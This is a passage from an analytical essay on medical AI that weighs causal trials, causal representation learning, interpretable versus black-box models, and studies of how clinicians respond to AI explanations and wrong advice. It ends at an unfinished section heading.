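Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly selects the caregivers who can see the model's predictions. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model is weaker, because other policies may have changed at the same time. Randomisation makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, if there are enough clusters and few patients drop out.

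But a trial answers only the question that it randomises. The ECG model could lead to several different trials:

| Chance decides | A benefit would show that | It would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which clinics see the ECG scores | Using the model helps patients | Why it helps |
| Which flagged patients get a defibrillator | The implant helps the people whom the model flags | Whether scarring causes the deaths |
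| Which patients get a drug that reduces scarring | Scarring contributes to the deaths, if the drug has no other relevant effect | Whether the model is a good way to choose patients |

A trial of the model would not settle whether treating the scars saves lives. The trial could fail even if the slurring is an excellent marker, for example because doctors ignore the scores. It could also succeed if the slurring causes nothing, because a marker doesn't have to be a cause to identify the right patients.

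The defibrillator trial looks feasible. If the implants halved a 7% annual death rate, a trial that followed about 630 flagged patients in each group for a year would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Finding enough patients for both groups would take nearly 60,000 ECGs, because the model flags only 2.2% of patients. Patient Care Online reports that prospective validation and randomised trials are still needed before the model can guide clinical decisions.

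### Methods that claim to learn causes from data

Trials and laboratory experiments are slow, so some researchers try to extract causes directly from data that hospitals already hold. This field is called causal representation learning. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Biomedical Observations*, assume that each modality m reflects a few hidden factors *z*, which may influence one another:

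zᵢ = gᵢ(causes of zᵢ, εᵢ)

data in modality m = gₘ(hidden factors of m, ηₘ)

Here ε is random variation in the factors, and η is variation that affects only one modality, such as noise in an image. The aim is to recover each factor separately without knowing in advance what the factors are.

The method relies on there being few causal links between modalities. Suppose breathing pauses in a sleep recording affect only the retina's blood vessels, and restlessness affects only its thickness. If a network mixed breathing pauses and restlessness into one factor, that factor would need links to both retinal features. Training penalises extra links, so it favours keeping the factors apart. Sun and colleagues prove that this works under several conditions:

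- Each modality preserves all the information about its own hidden factors.
- The factors in each modality have enough influence on the others.
- Links between modalities are sparse.
- The random variations are independent of one another.

In practice, researchers must also specify the number of hidden factors in advance, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic.

Hospital data can easily break these conditions. An X-ray doesn't preserve everything about the state of a lung, since different diseases can look the same on it. A hospital can also influence both a patient's scan and their laboratory values. If the hospital isn't one of the hidden factors, the random variations are no longer independent. Even if it is one and the method recovers it correctly, a researcher could mistake it for a biological factor.

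In simulations that satisfied the conditions, the method recovered the true links between modalities without error. It did worse when the links were denser. On artificial pictures with known causal rules, the factors it found had an average correlation of 0.85 with the true ones.

No one knows the true factors in real patients. Sun and colleagues applied the method to sleep recordings and photographs of both retinas, then used a standard algorithm to look for causal links with other health data. The algorithm linked a sleep factor to blood oxygen and a retinal factor in each eye to age, and both findings agree with earlier research. This agreement is weak evidence that the links are causal, because ordinary correlations would agree with earlier research too. The algorithm also linked the right retina to grip strength in the left hand, which could easily reflect general ageing.

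The word "causal" is even less justified for the method in *Robust Multimodal Representation Learning in Healthcare* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, January 2026). It splits a network into two streams, one for causal features and one for biased ones. The loss for the biased stream emphasises examples that the network already predicts confidently, on the theory that biases are easy to learn. Training also makes the streams as independent of each other as possible.

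But some true signs of disease are easy to learn, and some shortcuts, such as the grain left by a scanner, may be hard to learn. Making the two streams independent doesn't identify which one contains the shortcut, because they can be independent in either case. The final classifier also receives both streams, so it can still use the features that the method labels as biased.

Adding the method raised the AUC of one existing model from 0.900 to 0.922 for predicting deaths in the intensive care database MIMIC-IV, with similar gains on two other datasets. These gains are useful for prediction, but they don't show that the features are causal, since shortcuts can raise the AUC too. The other evidence is a plot in which the "causal" features separate patients by outcome more clearly, but a good shortcut would also do that.

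A more convincing test would use a system whose causes researchers already know and can change. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) does this outside medicine. With hospital data, researchers could reasonably start by adding a known shortcut, such as a mark on the X-rays of sicker patients, and checking which stream it ends up in.

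## Whether accuracy is enough without understanding

Tracing an association to a cause can take years, and hospitals often have to decide whether to use a model before then. Some philosophers argue that a hospital may use a model that nobody understands if good tests show it works. Critics reply that an accuracy figure leaves out something doctors need, though these critics disagree about what that is.

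### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London made the case for accuracy in a 2019 essay. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. But confident explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died.

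London concludes that where medicine knows little about causes, careful testing should count for more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk. Doctors' judgements are often opaque too, since the reasons they give afterwards may not be what led them to a decision. But London doesn't accept a high AUC as sufficient, and says developers should also name the exact task, test the model on varied datasets and compare it with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients. By that standard, the ECG model for sudden cardiac death isn't ready, regardless of what the slurred wave means.

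Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop a related view called computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this comes from outside the algorithm:

- checks against known solutions and real data
- tests of whether the results depend on quirks of the model
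- a record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue against explanation tools. If a program draws heatmaps to explain a diagnostic model, a doctor has no reason to believe them unless the program is reliable, and the program may be as hard to inspect as the model. Using another program to explain the first would raise the same problem. The saliency maps that barely changed when researchers randomised a network's weights show that this concern is real. However, the argument doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly. Researchers can also test an explanation tool by experiment, which is how the two want them to judge the diagnostic model.

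A bad model could meet most of their criteria. A collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest tubes could build a long record of success, and experts who compared its results with the final diagnoses would approve of it.

Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between hospitals, and they count transparency as further evidence of reliability. They distinguish trusting a result from acting on it. Two doctors might both believe a warning that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One might give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

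### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Researchers calculate a model's AUC without changing anyone's treatment, so the calculation does not test an intervention as a drug trial does. The trials that London demands would test the models as interventions.

Another difference would remain even after a successful trial. A drug acts on the patient's body, and its effect doesn't change when the hospital buys new scanners. A model's accuracy can depend on the scanners, on which patients other clinics refer and on when doctors order tests. Suppose the collapsed-lung detector catches 95% of cases with a chest tube and 40% of those without one. Its overall sensitivity depends on the mix of patients:

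test hospital, 80% with a tube: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84

emergency department, 10% with a tube: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.40 ≈ 0.46

An emergency doctor who knows about the tubes would ignore a negative result for a patient without a tube, but the 84% figure alone gives a doctor no reason to do so.

This is a strong reply to London, but not a decisive one, because drugs have a milder version of the same problem. London points out that patients in the clinic often differ from those in trials. Doctors must judge whether the trial result still applies to their patients. They often can, because they know something about how the drug behaves. If the kidneys clear a drug, for example, a doctor can expect it to build up in a patient with kidney failure, even if the trial included no such patients. A doctor using an opaque model has no comparable knowledge to reason from.

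A hospital could find the detector's weakness without understanding its inner workings, by comparing its results with and without a tube. But someone has to suspect the tube before making that comparison, and explanation techniques are useful for raising such suspicions. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together.

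Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs for another reason. Medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for instance, because the machines can fail in ways that hospitals want to control. Cinà and colleagues add that hospitals don't have to choose between testing and explanation. An explanation could expose an implausible model before anyone starts a slow and expensive trial. This would work well for the chest tube, but it is riskier for hidden associations, because a real but unknown sign of disease could also look implausible at first.

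How much opacity matters also depends on whether a doctor reviews each result. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Equally accurate models that use different features

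Accuracy has a further limitation that matters most to people who want to learn something from a model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

For example, suppose that at one hospital every X-ray with haze in the lungs also has a scanner mark, and no other X-ray has either. Haze and mark are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and training produces a model of this form:

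score = *w* × haze + (1 − *w*) × mark

An X-ray with both features scores 1 and an X-ray with neither scores 0, whatever the value of *w*. All these models therefore have the same AUC on the hospital's test set. At another hospital, a patient with haze but no mark gets a score of *w*. A model with *w* = 0.9 would flag this patient and a model with *w* = 0.1 would not. Which model the developer gets may depend only on the random numbers used at the start of training.

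D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data favour a shortcut. For instance, surgical ink around a mole reflects a dermatologist's suspicion, which may rest on information that isn't in the photograph. The most accurate model on those data has to use the ink, so every training run should produce the same fault, whereas the runs differ if the process is underspecified.

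Developers can therefore train a model several times, changing only the random seed, and test each version on patients who have one feature without the other. If every version does equally badly, the problem is probably in the training data. If some do well and others badly, the training process is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues ran such experiments on systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found evidence of underspecification in all of them.

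This weakens the argument from validated accuracy in two ways. First, a successful trial supports only the model the researchers tested, and a retrained version with the same AUC could rely on something else. Second, a high AUC shows that something in the data is associated with the disease, but not what. London could accept both points, because they affect what a hospital must retest and what a scientist can conclude, not whether a well-tested model helps patients.

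### Missing evidence or a closed box

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that our understanding of a disease or other phenomenon is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and not by the model's opacity.

A model can be completely transparent and still explain nothing about the world. The economist Thomas Schelling built a model of segregation with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but the model couldn't explain why real cities are segregated until researchers had evidence that people choose where to live in a similar way.

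Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One detects melanoma from photographs. Doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. Another predicts people's sexual orientation from dating photographs. Its developers saw it as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but the network also detected grooming and poses, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

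Deep Patient falls between these. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained it on the records of about 700,000 patients and tested it on 78 medical problems. It was surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. The researchers suggested that this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of testing doesn't distinguish the people who will develop it. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

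If frequent blood tests raised Deep Patient's predicted risk of liver cancer, a complete list of the network's weights could confirm this, but it couldn't show why the tests were frequent. An undiagnosed tumour might already be making the patient ill, or a doctor might suspect cancer. To find out, researchers could read the doctors' notes or study patients who had blood tests on a fixed schedule. Sullivan is right that this evidence has to come from outside the model.

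The melanoma example is less convincing because it assumes that the network relies on the mole. The dermatology audit found that several classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, and what doctors know about moles can't justify a prediction based on a pink tint. Researchers need to know which feature a model uses before they can look for evidence that links it to the disease. Sullivan concedes that knowing only a model's inputs and outputs would provide little understanding, but expects saliency maps and similar tests to supply enough detail, which is optimistic given how those maps perform.

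Opacity is therefore often why the evidence is missing, but it isn't always an obstacle. The clue about Deep Patient came from a pattern in its mistakes, which its developers noticed without examining the network's inner workings.

### Models that people can read from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) would avoid the problem by using only interpretable models for important decisions. Such a model, for example a short list of rules or a points score, can be understood without a separate explanation. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model in every case, the hospital could use the explanation instead of the model.

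Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, especially for tables of meaningful measurements. Part of the argument is that if the data allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which is what worries D'Amour and colleagues, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. This is plausible, but with so many possible models, the readable one may use different features from the black box. That difference matters to a scientist who wants to know what the black box found, though not to a hospital that only wants good predictions.

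A recent study supports Rudin's view on tabular data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten kinds of model trained on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. The interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine. Like the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, it adds up readable curves.

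| Model | AUC, all 39 features | AUC, two features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (many decision trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (large pretrained model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Using the interpretable model lowered performance by 0.001, while removing two features, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest CT scan, had about 50 times as large an effect. Both can result from a heart attack, so they are useless for finding people whom doctors haven't yet diagnosed. The interpretable model relied on them as readily as the other models did. A person could see this in its curves, but still had to decide that the features didn't belong in the model.

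The study also tested whether transparency makes a model easier to repair. With a single cut-off, the interpretable model detected 75.4% of the women who had had a heart attack and 89.0% of the men. Editing its curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 1. But retraining the model with different weights for different patients worked equally well, as did using a separate cut-off for each sex. Both of these methods also work on opaque models, but editing the curves lets others check exactly what changed.

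Other comparisons of tabular models are less one-sided:

- *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network, matched the opaque tree model XGBoost on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on three.
- *TabTune* (2025) reports that large pretrained models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than tree models such as XGBoost on general datasets. TabICL had almost no such lead in the heart attack survey, so the cost of avoiding these models probably varies with the data.
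- Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, made only the last step of such models readable, so that each prediction is a weighted average of the known outcomes in the training data. Performance on 55 datasets was on par with the opaque versions. A doctor could see which past patients counted most, but not why the earlier layers treated them as similar.

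Interpretable models can also take more work to build, as Rudin admits. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep a model very small took significantly longer to train.

Rudin has much less evidence for images, mainly from networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a blue jay, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But a pixel has no meaning by itself, so a network still has to compute the similarity in layers that nobody can interpret. A patch of lung might match a typical pneumonia patch because of the haze or because of the scanner's grain, and a doctor looking at the two patches could not tell which.

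In recent work on scans, experiments that kept only ten of a model's activations or features preserved much of its performance. The networks that computed them were still opaque, so the experiments give only a rough idea of how much performance a radiologist looking for disease would lose by using a fully readable model.

Rudin also doubts that only black boxes can find hidden patterns, because an interpretable model might find and use the same ones. That works if the relevant feature is already a column in a table, as asthma was in the pneumonia data. It's harder if nobody has thought to measure the feature. Rudin allows for this by accepting opaque models as tools for discovery, though not generally as the final product. The Alzheimer's project went from one to the other, starting with an opaque DNA model and ending with a simple classifier based on fragment length.

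Rudin's strongest policy proposal would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend for medical images, where an equally accurate interpretable model may not exist, and hospitals would at least learn how much accuracy they gain by accepting a black box.

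### Explanations for one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam agree that explanations can help people study a model in general but argue against relying on them for individual patients. In Cinà and colleagues' account of the argument, users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, so they fall back on intuition.

The difference is partly that a developer can compare heatmaps from many patients. Suppose a heatmap method highlights the area the model relied on for 80% of patients and a random area for the rest. If 150 of 200 heatmaps highlight a chest tube, a developer can be confident that the model often relies on it, because random errors wouldn't keep highlighting the same object. A doctor with a single heatmap can't tell whether it is wrong.

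Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mostly to images, where a heatmap shows a location but not what the model recognised there. The entries in a health record have clear meanings, so if an explanation names body mass index and glucose, a doctor may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible.

That is only partly convincing, because a readable explanation may not reflect how the model reached its prediction. A glucose result, like a lactate result, may stand in for a doctor's decision to order the test. The doctor's check is also least useful for hidden associations, because doctors can recognise a bad reason for a familiar diagnosis but have no basis for judging whether pale eyelids should count as evidence of poorly controlled diabetes.

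Cinà and colleagues also suggest that doctors could report explanations that look wrong, which might expose faults the developers hadn't foreseen. This is a better use of explanations, and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam could largely agree with it because the evidence would come from many patients.

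## What clinicians do when they are shown explanations

Researchers can run experiments to test whether an explanation helps a doctor with one patient. Typically, clinicians diagnose some cases alone, some with a model's prediction, and some with the prediction and an explanation. The model has to be wrong in some cases, because otherwise an explanation that merely made clinicians agree with the model more often would look like an improvement.

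Automation bias is the habit of accepting automated advice too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

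Wrong advice can also change where doctors look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they examined those images less. The AI missed the cancer in only 14 of the 60 test mammograms, according to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026).

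Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues define over-reliance as following a model when it is worse than the clinician, and under-reliance as ignoring it when it is better. A good explanation should reduce both.

### Heatmaps and a deliberately biased model

The best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether heatmaps could protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays and laboratory results, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

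Each participant assessed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three of which were deliberately biased. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

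Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far it changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have done nothing, or they may have undone more than half of the harm, but they clearly didn't undo all of it.

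This isn't surprising, given how much a clinician had to work out from a bright patch over a bone. The clinician had to remember that thin bones are a sign of old age, infer that the model was using age instead of the appearance of the lungs, and then decide how much to discount its prediction for a patient who might still have pneumonia.

### Which outcomes researchers measure

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. About two thirds of them involved ten or fewer clinicians. The table counts only studies that measured an outcome directly.

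| Outcome | Studies | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Preference between methods | 18 | 14 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 |

Explanations did worst on safety, which researchers also tested least. Both favourable safety results came from unusual types of explanation. One showed clinicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases. The studies had 10 and 16 participants, so the results are promising but far from conclusive.

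The six outcomes don't include detecting a shortcut. Even Jabbour and colleagues mainly measured whether clinicians reached the right diagnosis, which is different from whether they could tell what the model was relying on. A clinician might distrust a biased model for the wrong reason and still diagnose the patient correctly.

Trust and confidence are poor substitutes for the outcomes that researchers seldom measure. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Across all the explanation methods tested, 50% trusted false diagnoses.

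Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Seeing a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations that compared parts of each image with training images reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant. The explanations slightly raised the participants' confidence but had no significant effect on their trust in the model or their reliance on it.

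The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and on 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants who copied its estimates would have done better than the group's average, even when the group had explanations.

Two other studies that Ud Din and colleagues rate at low risk of bias also found little benefit from heatmaps. In the first, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When a heatmap led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In the second, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during real COVID-19 care. The model was accurate,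 but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a broader review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. Without all three, it is hard to know why an explanation failed. The emergency physicians may have distrusted the model or already known the answer.

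### Written reasons for radiologists

Written explanations did better in a 2026 trial, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help, with a diagnosis from GPT-4, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with a diagnosis and step-by-step reasons. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

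Part of this gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasons and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers compared only cases in which GPT-4's advice was equally correct in every format, the step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. There was still an advantage for the reasons in a statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the advice, so it is unclear whether the reasons themselves helped.

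When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. This gives little support to the researchers' belief that step-by-step reasons help radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. The reasons seem to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. The list of five diagnoses was much more misleading. Radiologists followed its wrong first choice 80.0% of the time, although the cases GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats.

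Adding sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had physicians answer 16 questions alone, then showed them a model's answer and the documents it cited. The physicians judged whether each document supported the answer. As the title indicates, the help made physicians more accurate but also led to false reliance.

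### Annotated brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reported on a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The trial has the same design and number of participants as the study in an earlier preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They read every scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans.

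Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For example, a clinician who was right 80% of the time without help would be right about 88% with it. This comparison includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it overstates what the marks added. But Gaube and colleagues report that the marks reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding. The marks didn't significantly reduce reading time.

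Under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance in this trial. The mix of correct and wrong predictions may partly explain this. If clinicians reject 10% of correct advice and accept 30% of wrong advice, 1,000 scans with 800 correct predictions would lead to 80 errors from under-reliance and 60 from over-reliance, even though the clinicians are three times as likely to mishandle wrong advice. With fewer than 750 correct predictions, over-reliance would cause more errors.

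The marks also serve a different purpose from an explanation of a hidden association. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a CT scan and decide whether it is blood, but nobody could check a mark this way if it pointed to a sign that medicine doesn't yet recognise.

### Expertise and the order of advice

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran parallel experiments with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Each person assessed 12 photographs of skin with the help of an AI prediction, accompanied by either a confidence score, a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw the prediction first.

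Members of the public had to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The AI classified 10 of every 12 images correctly. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
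| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The overall gain depends on how often the AI is right. For written explanations, it is (10/12) × 13.4 − (2/12) × 21.1, or about 7.7 points. If the AI were right only 40% of the time for some group of patients, and people reacted to it in the same way, written explanations would lower accuracy by about 7.3 points, compared with 5.3 for a prediction alone. Shortcuts concentrate a model's errors in particular patients, such as those with a collapsed lung and no chest tube. An explanation could therefore raise average accuracy while lowering it for those patients.

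The physicians had the much harder task of naming the condition from a photograph alone. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 and reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. In the 2025 version, the written explanations helped them least, but the 8.1-point difference from a prediction alone could easily be due to chance.

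Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the physicians resisted it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, and one who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which suggests that expertise offers some protection.

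The evidence about order is also mixed. According to the paper's summary, seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. But once everyone had seen the same information, final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two orders in either group. Seeing the AI's answer first did increase the share of participants whom the researchers classed as deferential, by 19 points among physicians who read written explanations. With about 19 physicians in each group, that is roughly four people. The researchers classed anyone who was right only when the AI was right as deferential, which would include a physician who ignored the AI and found the other cases too hard.

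Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is still sensible, since it costs little and preserves an independent opinion.

### Planted errors in mammograms

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the most favourable result for heatmaps, from a 2026 study in *European Radiology*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, it misled them in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

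This contradicts the 2023 trial, but it may not apply to a real shortcut. The radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last session, after they had read the same images twice. More importantly, the researchers altered the recommendation and not the model. If the heatmap still reflected the model's original output, it could have conflicted with the altered advice and revealed the error. When a model relies on a shortcut, its prediction and its heatmap come from the same faulty calculation, so they may agree.

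### Why one explained case rarely reveals a shortcut

All these experiments used local explanations, which concern a single prediction, whereas global explanations describe how a model behaves in general. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports a trial in which local explanations led radiologists and other physicians to trust an AI diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was right.

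A shortcut is a pattern across patients. A collapsed-lung detector that relies on chest tubes would score two patients with the same lungs differently if only one had a tube. A doctor with one patient sees only half of that comparison. If the patient has both a collapsed lung and a tube, the prediction is correct, and a heatmap that highlights the tube also covers part of the chest where a doctor would expect to find the disease, so neither looks wrong.

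Seeing a few more patients doesn't help much. In the earlier example, the detector catches 95% of collapsed lungs with a tube and 40% of those without one. If a doctor sees ten cases in a year, two of them without a tube, the detector will probably miss at least one of those two. But a detector with no shortcut and the same overall sensitivity of 84% would also miss at least one of them 29% of the time, so the doctor would have little reason to suspect the tube.

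A department can check without a heatmap whether a detector misses more collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a tube. For example, its records might include 500 collapsed lungs, of which the detector caught 380 of the 400 with a tube and 40 of the 100 without. A detector that worked equally well for both groups would catch about 84 of those 100, and would rarely catch fewer than 77 by chance.

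The same approach would have exposed the biased pneumonia model in the 2023 trial, because a graph of the model's scores against age would have shown a jump at 80. A clinician looking at a single 84-year-old patient could not have seen that jump.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that overall accuracy can stay high when the test data share the training data's misleading correlations. The department therefore has to separate its patients by the suspected shortcut.

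### Who should check what

The trials give little reason to expect individual clinicians to detect shortcuts. Clinicians, departments and developers can see different things, so it makes sense to divide the checks among them based on what each can see.

| Who | What they can see | What they should check |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | One patient, including facts that the model never received | Whether the prediction fits an independent diagnosis, and whether any stated facts are true |
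| Department | Scores, diagnoses and treatments of many local patients | Whether the model works equally well with and without the suspected shortcut |
| Developer | The model's weights and training data | Whether altering the suspected feature changes the prediction, and whether retraining removes the problem |

A clinician is well placed to notice that a patient differs from those on whom the model was tested, for instance because the patient has had no treatment yet. Clinicians should also report predictions that seem odd, even if they can't say what is wrong. One report is weak evidence, but with ten similar ones the department would know which groups to compare.

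The department's main job is to run the stratified check on local patients and repeat it when the hospital buys a scanner, changes a referral rule or installs a new version of the model. The check needs diagnoses that the model didn't influence. If doctors tend to accept the model's answers, their final diagnoses will match those answers and the records won't show its mistakes.

Usually only the developer can repair the model, but clinicians may know better what to look for. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a clinician suspected that a collapsed-lung model would rely on chest drains and asked an AI coding agent to reduce this dependence. On the internal test data, the partial correlation between collapsed lung and chest drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The developer would have to test separately whether the new model relies on another sign of treatment.

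Developers should also test explanations on clinicians before release. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* offers a useful design. In ten cases, the researchers kept the model's recommended insulin dose but secretly replaced its reasons with shuffled ones. If clinicians accept a dose just as readily with nonsensical reasons, the explanations reassure them but don't help them judge the dose.

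### What clinicians are entitled to be told

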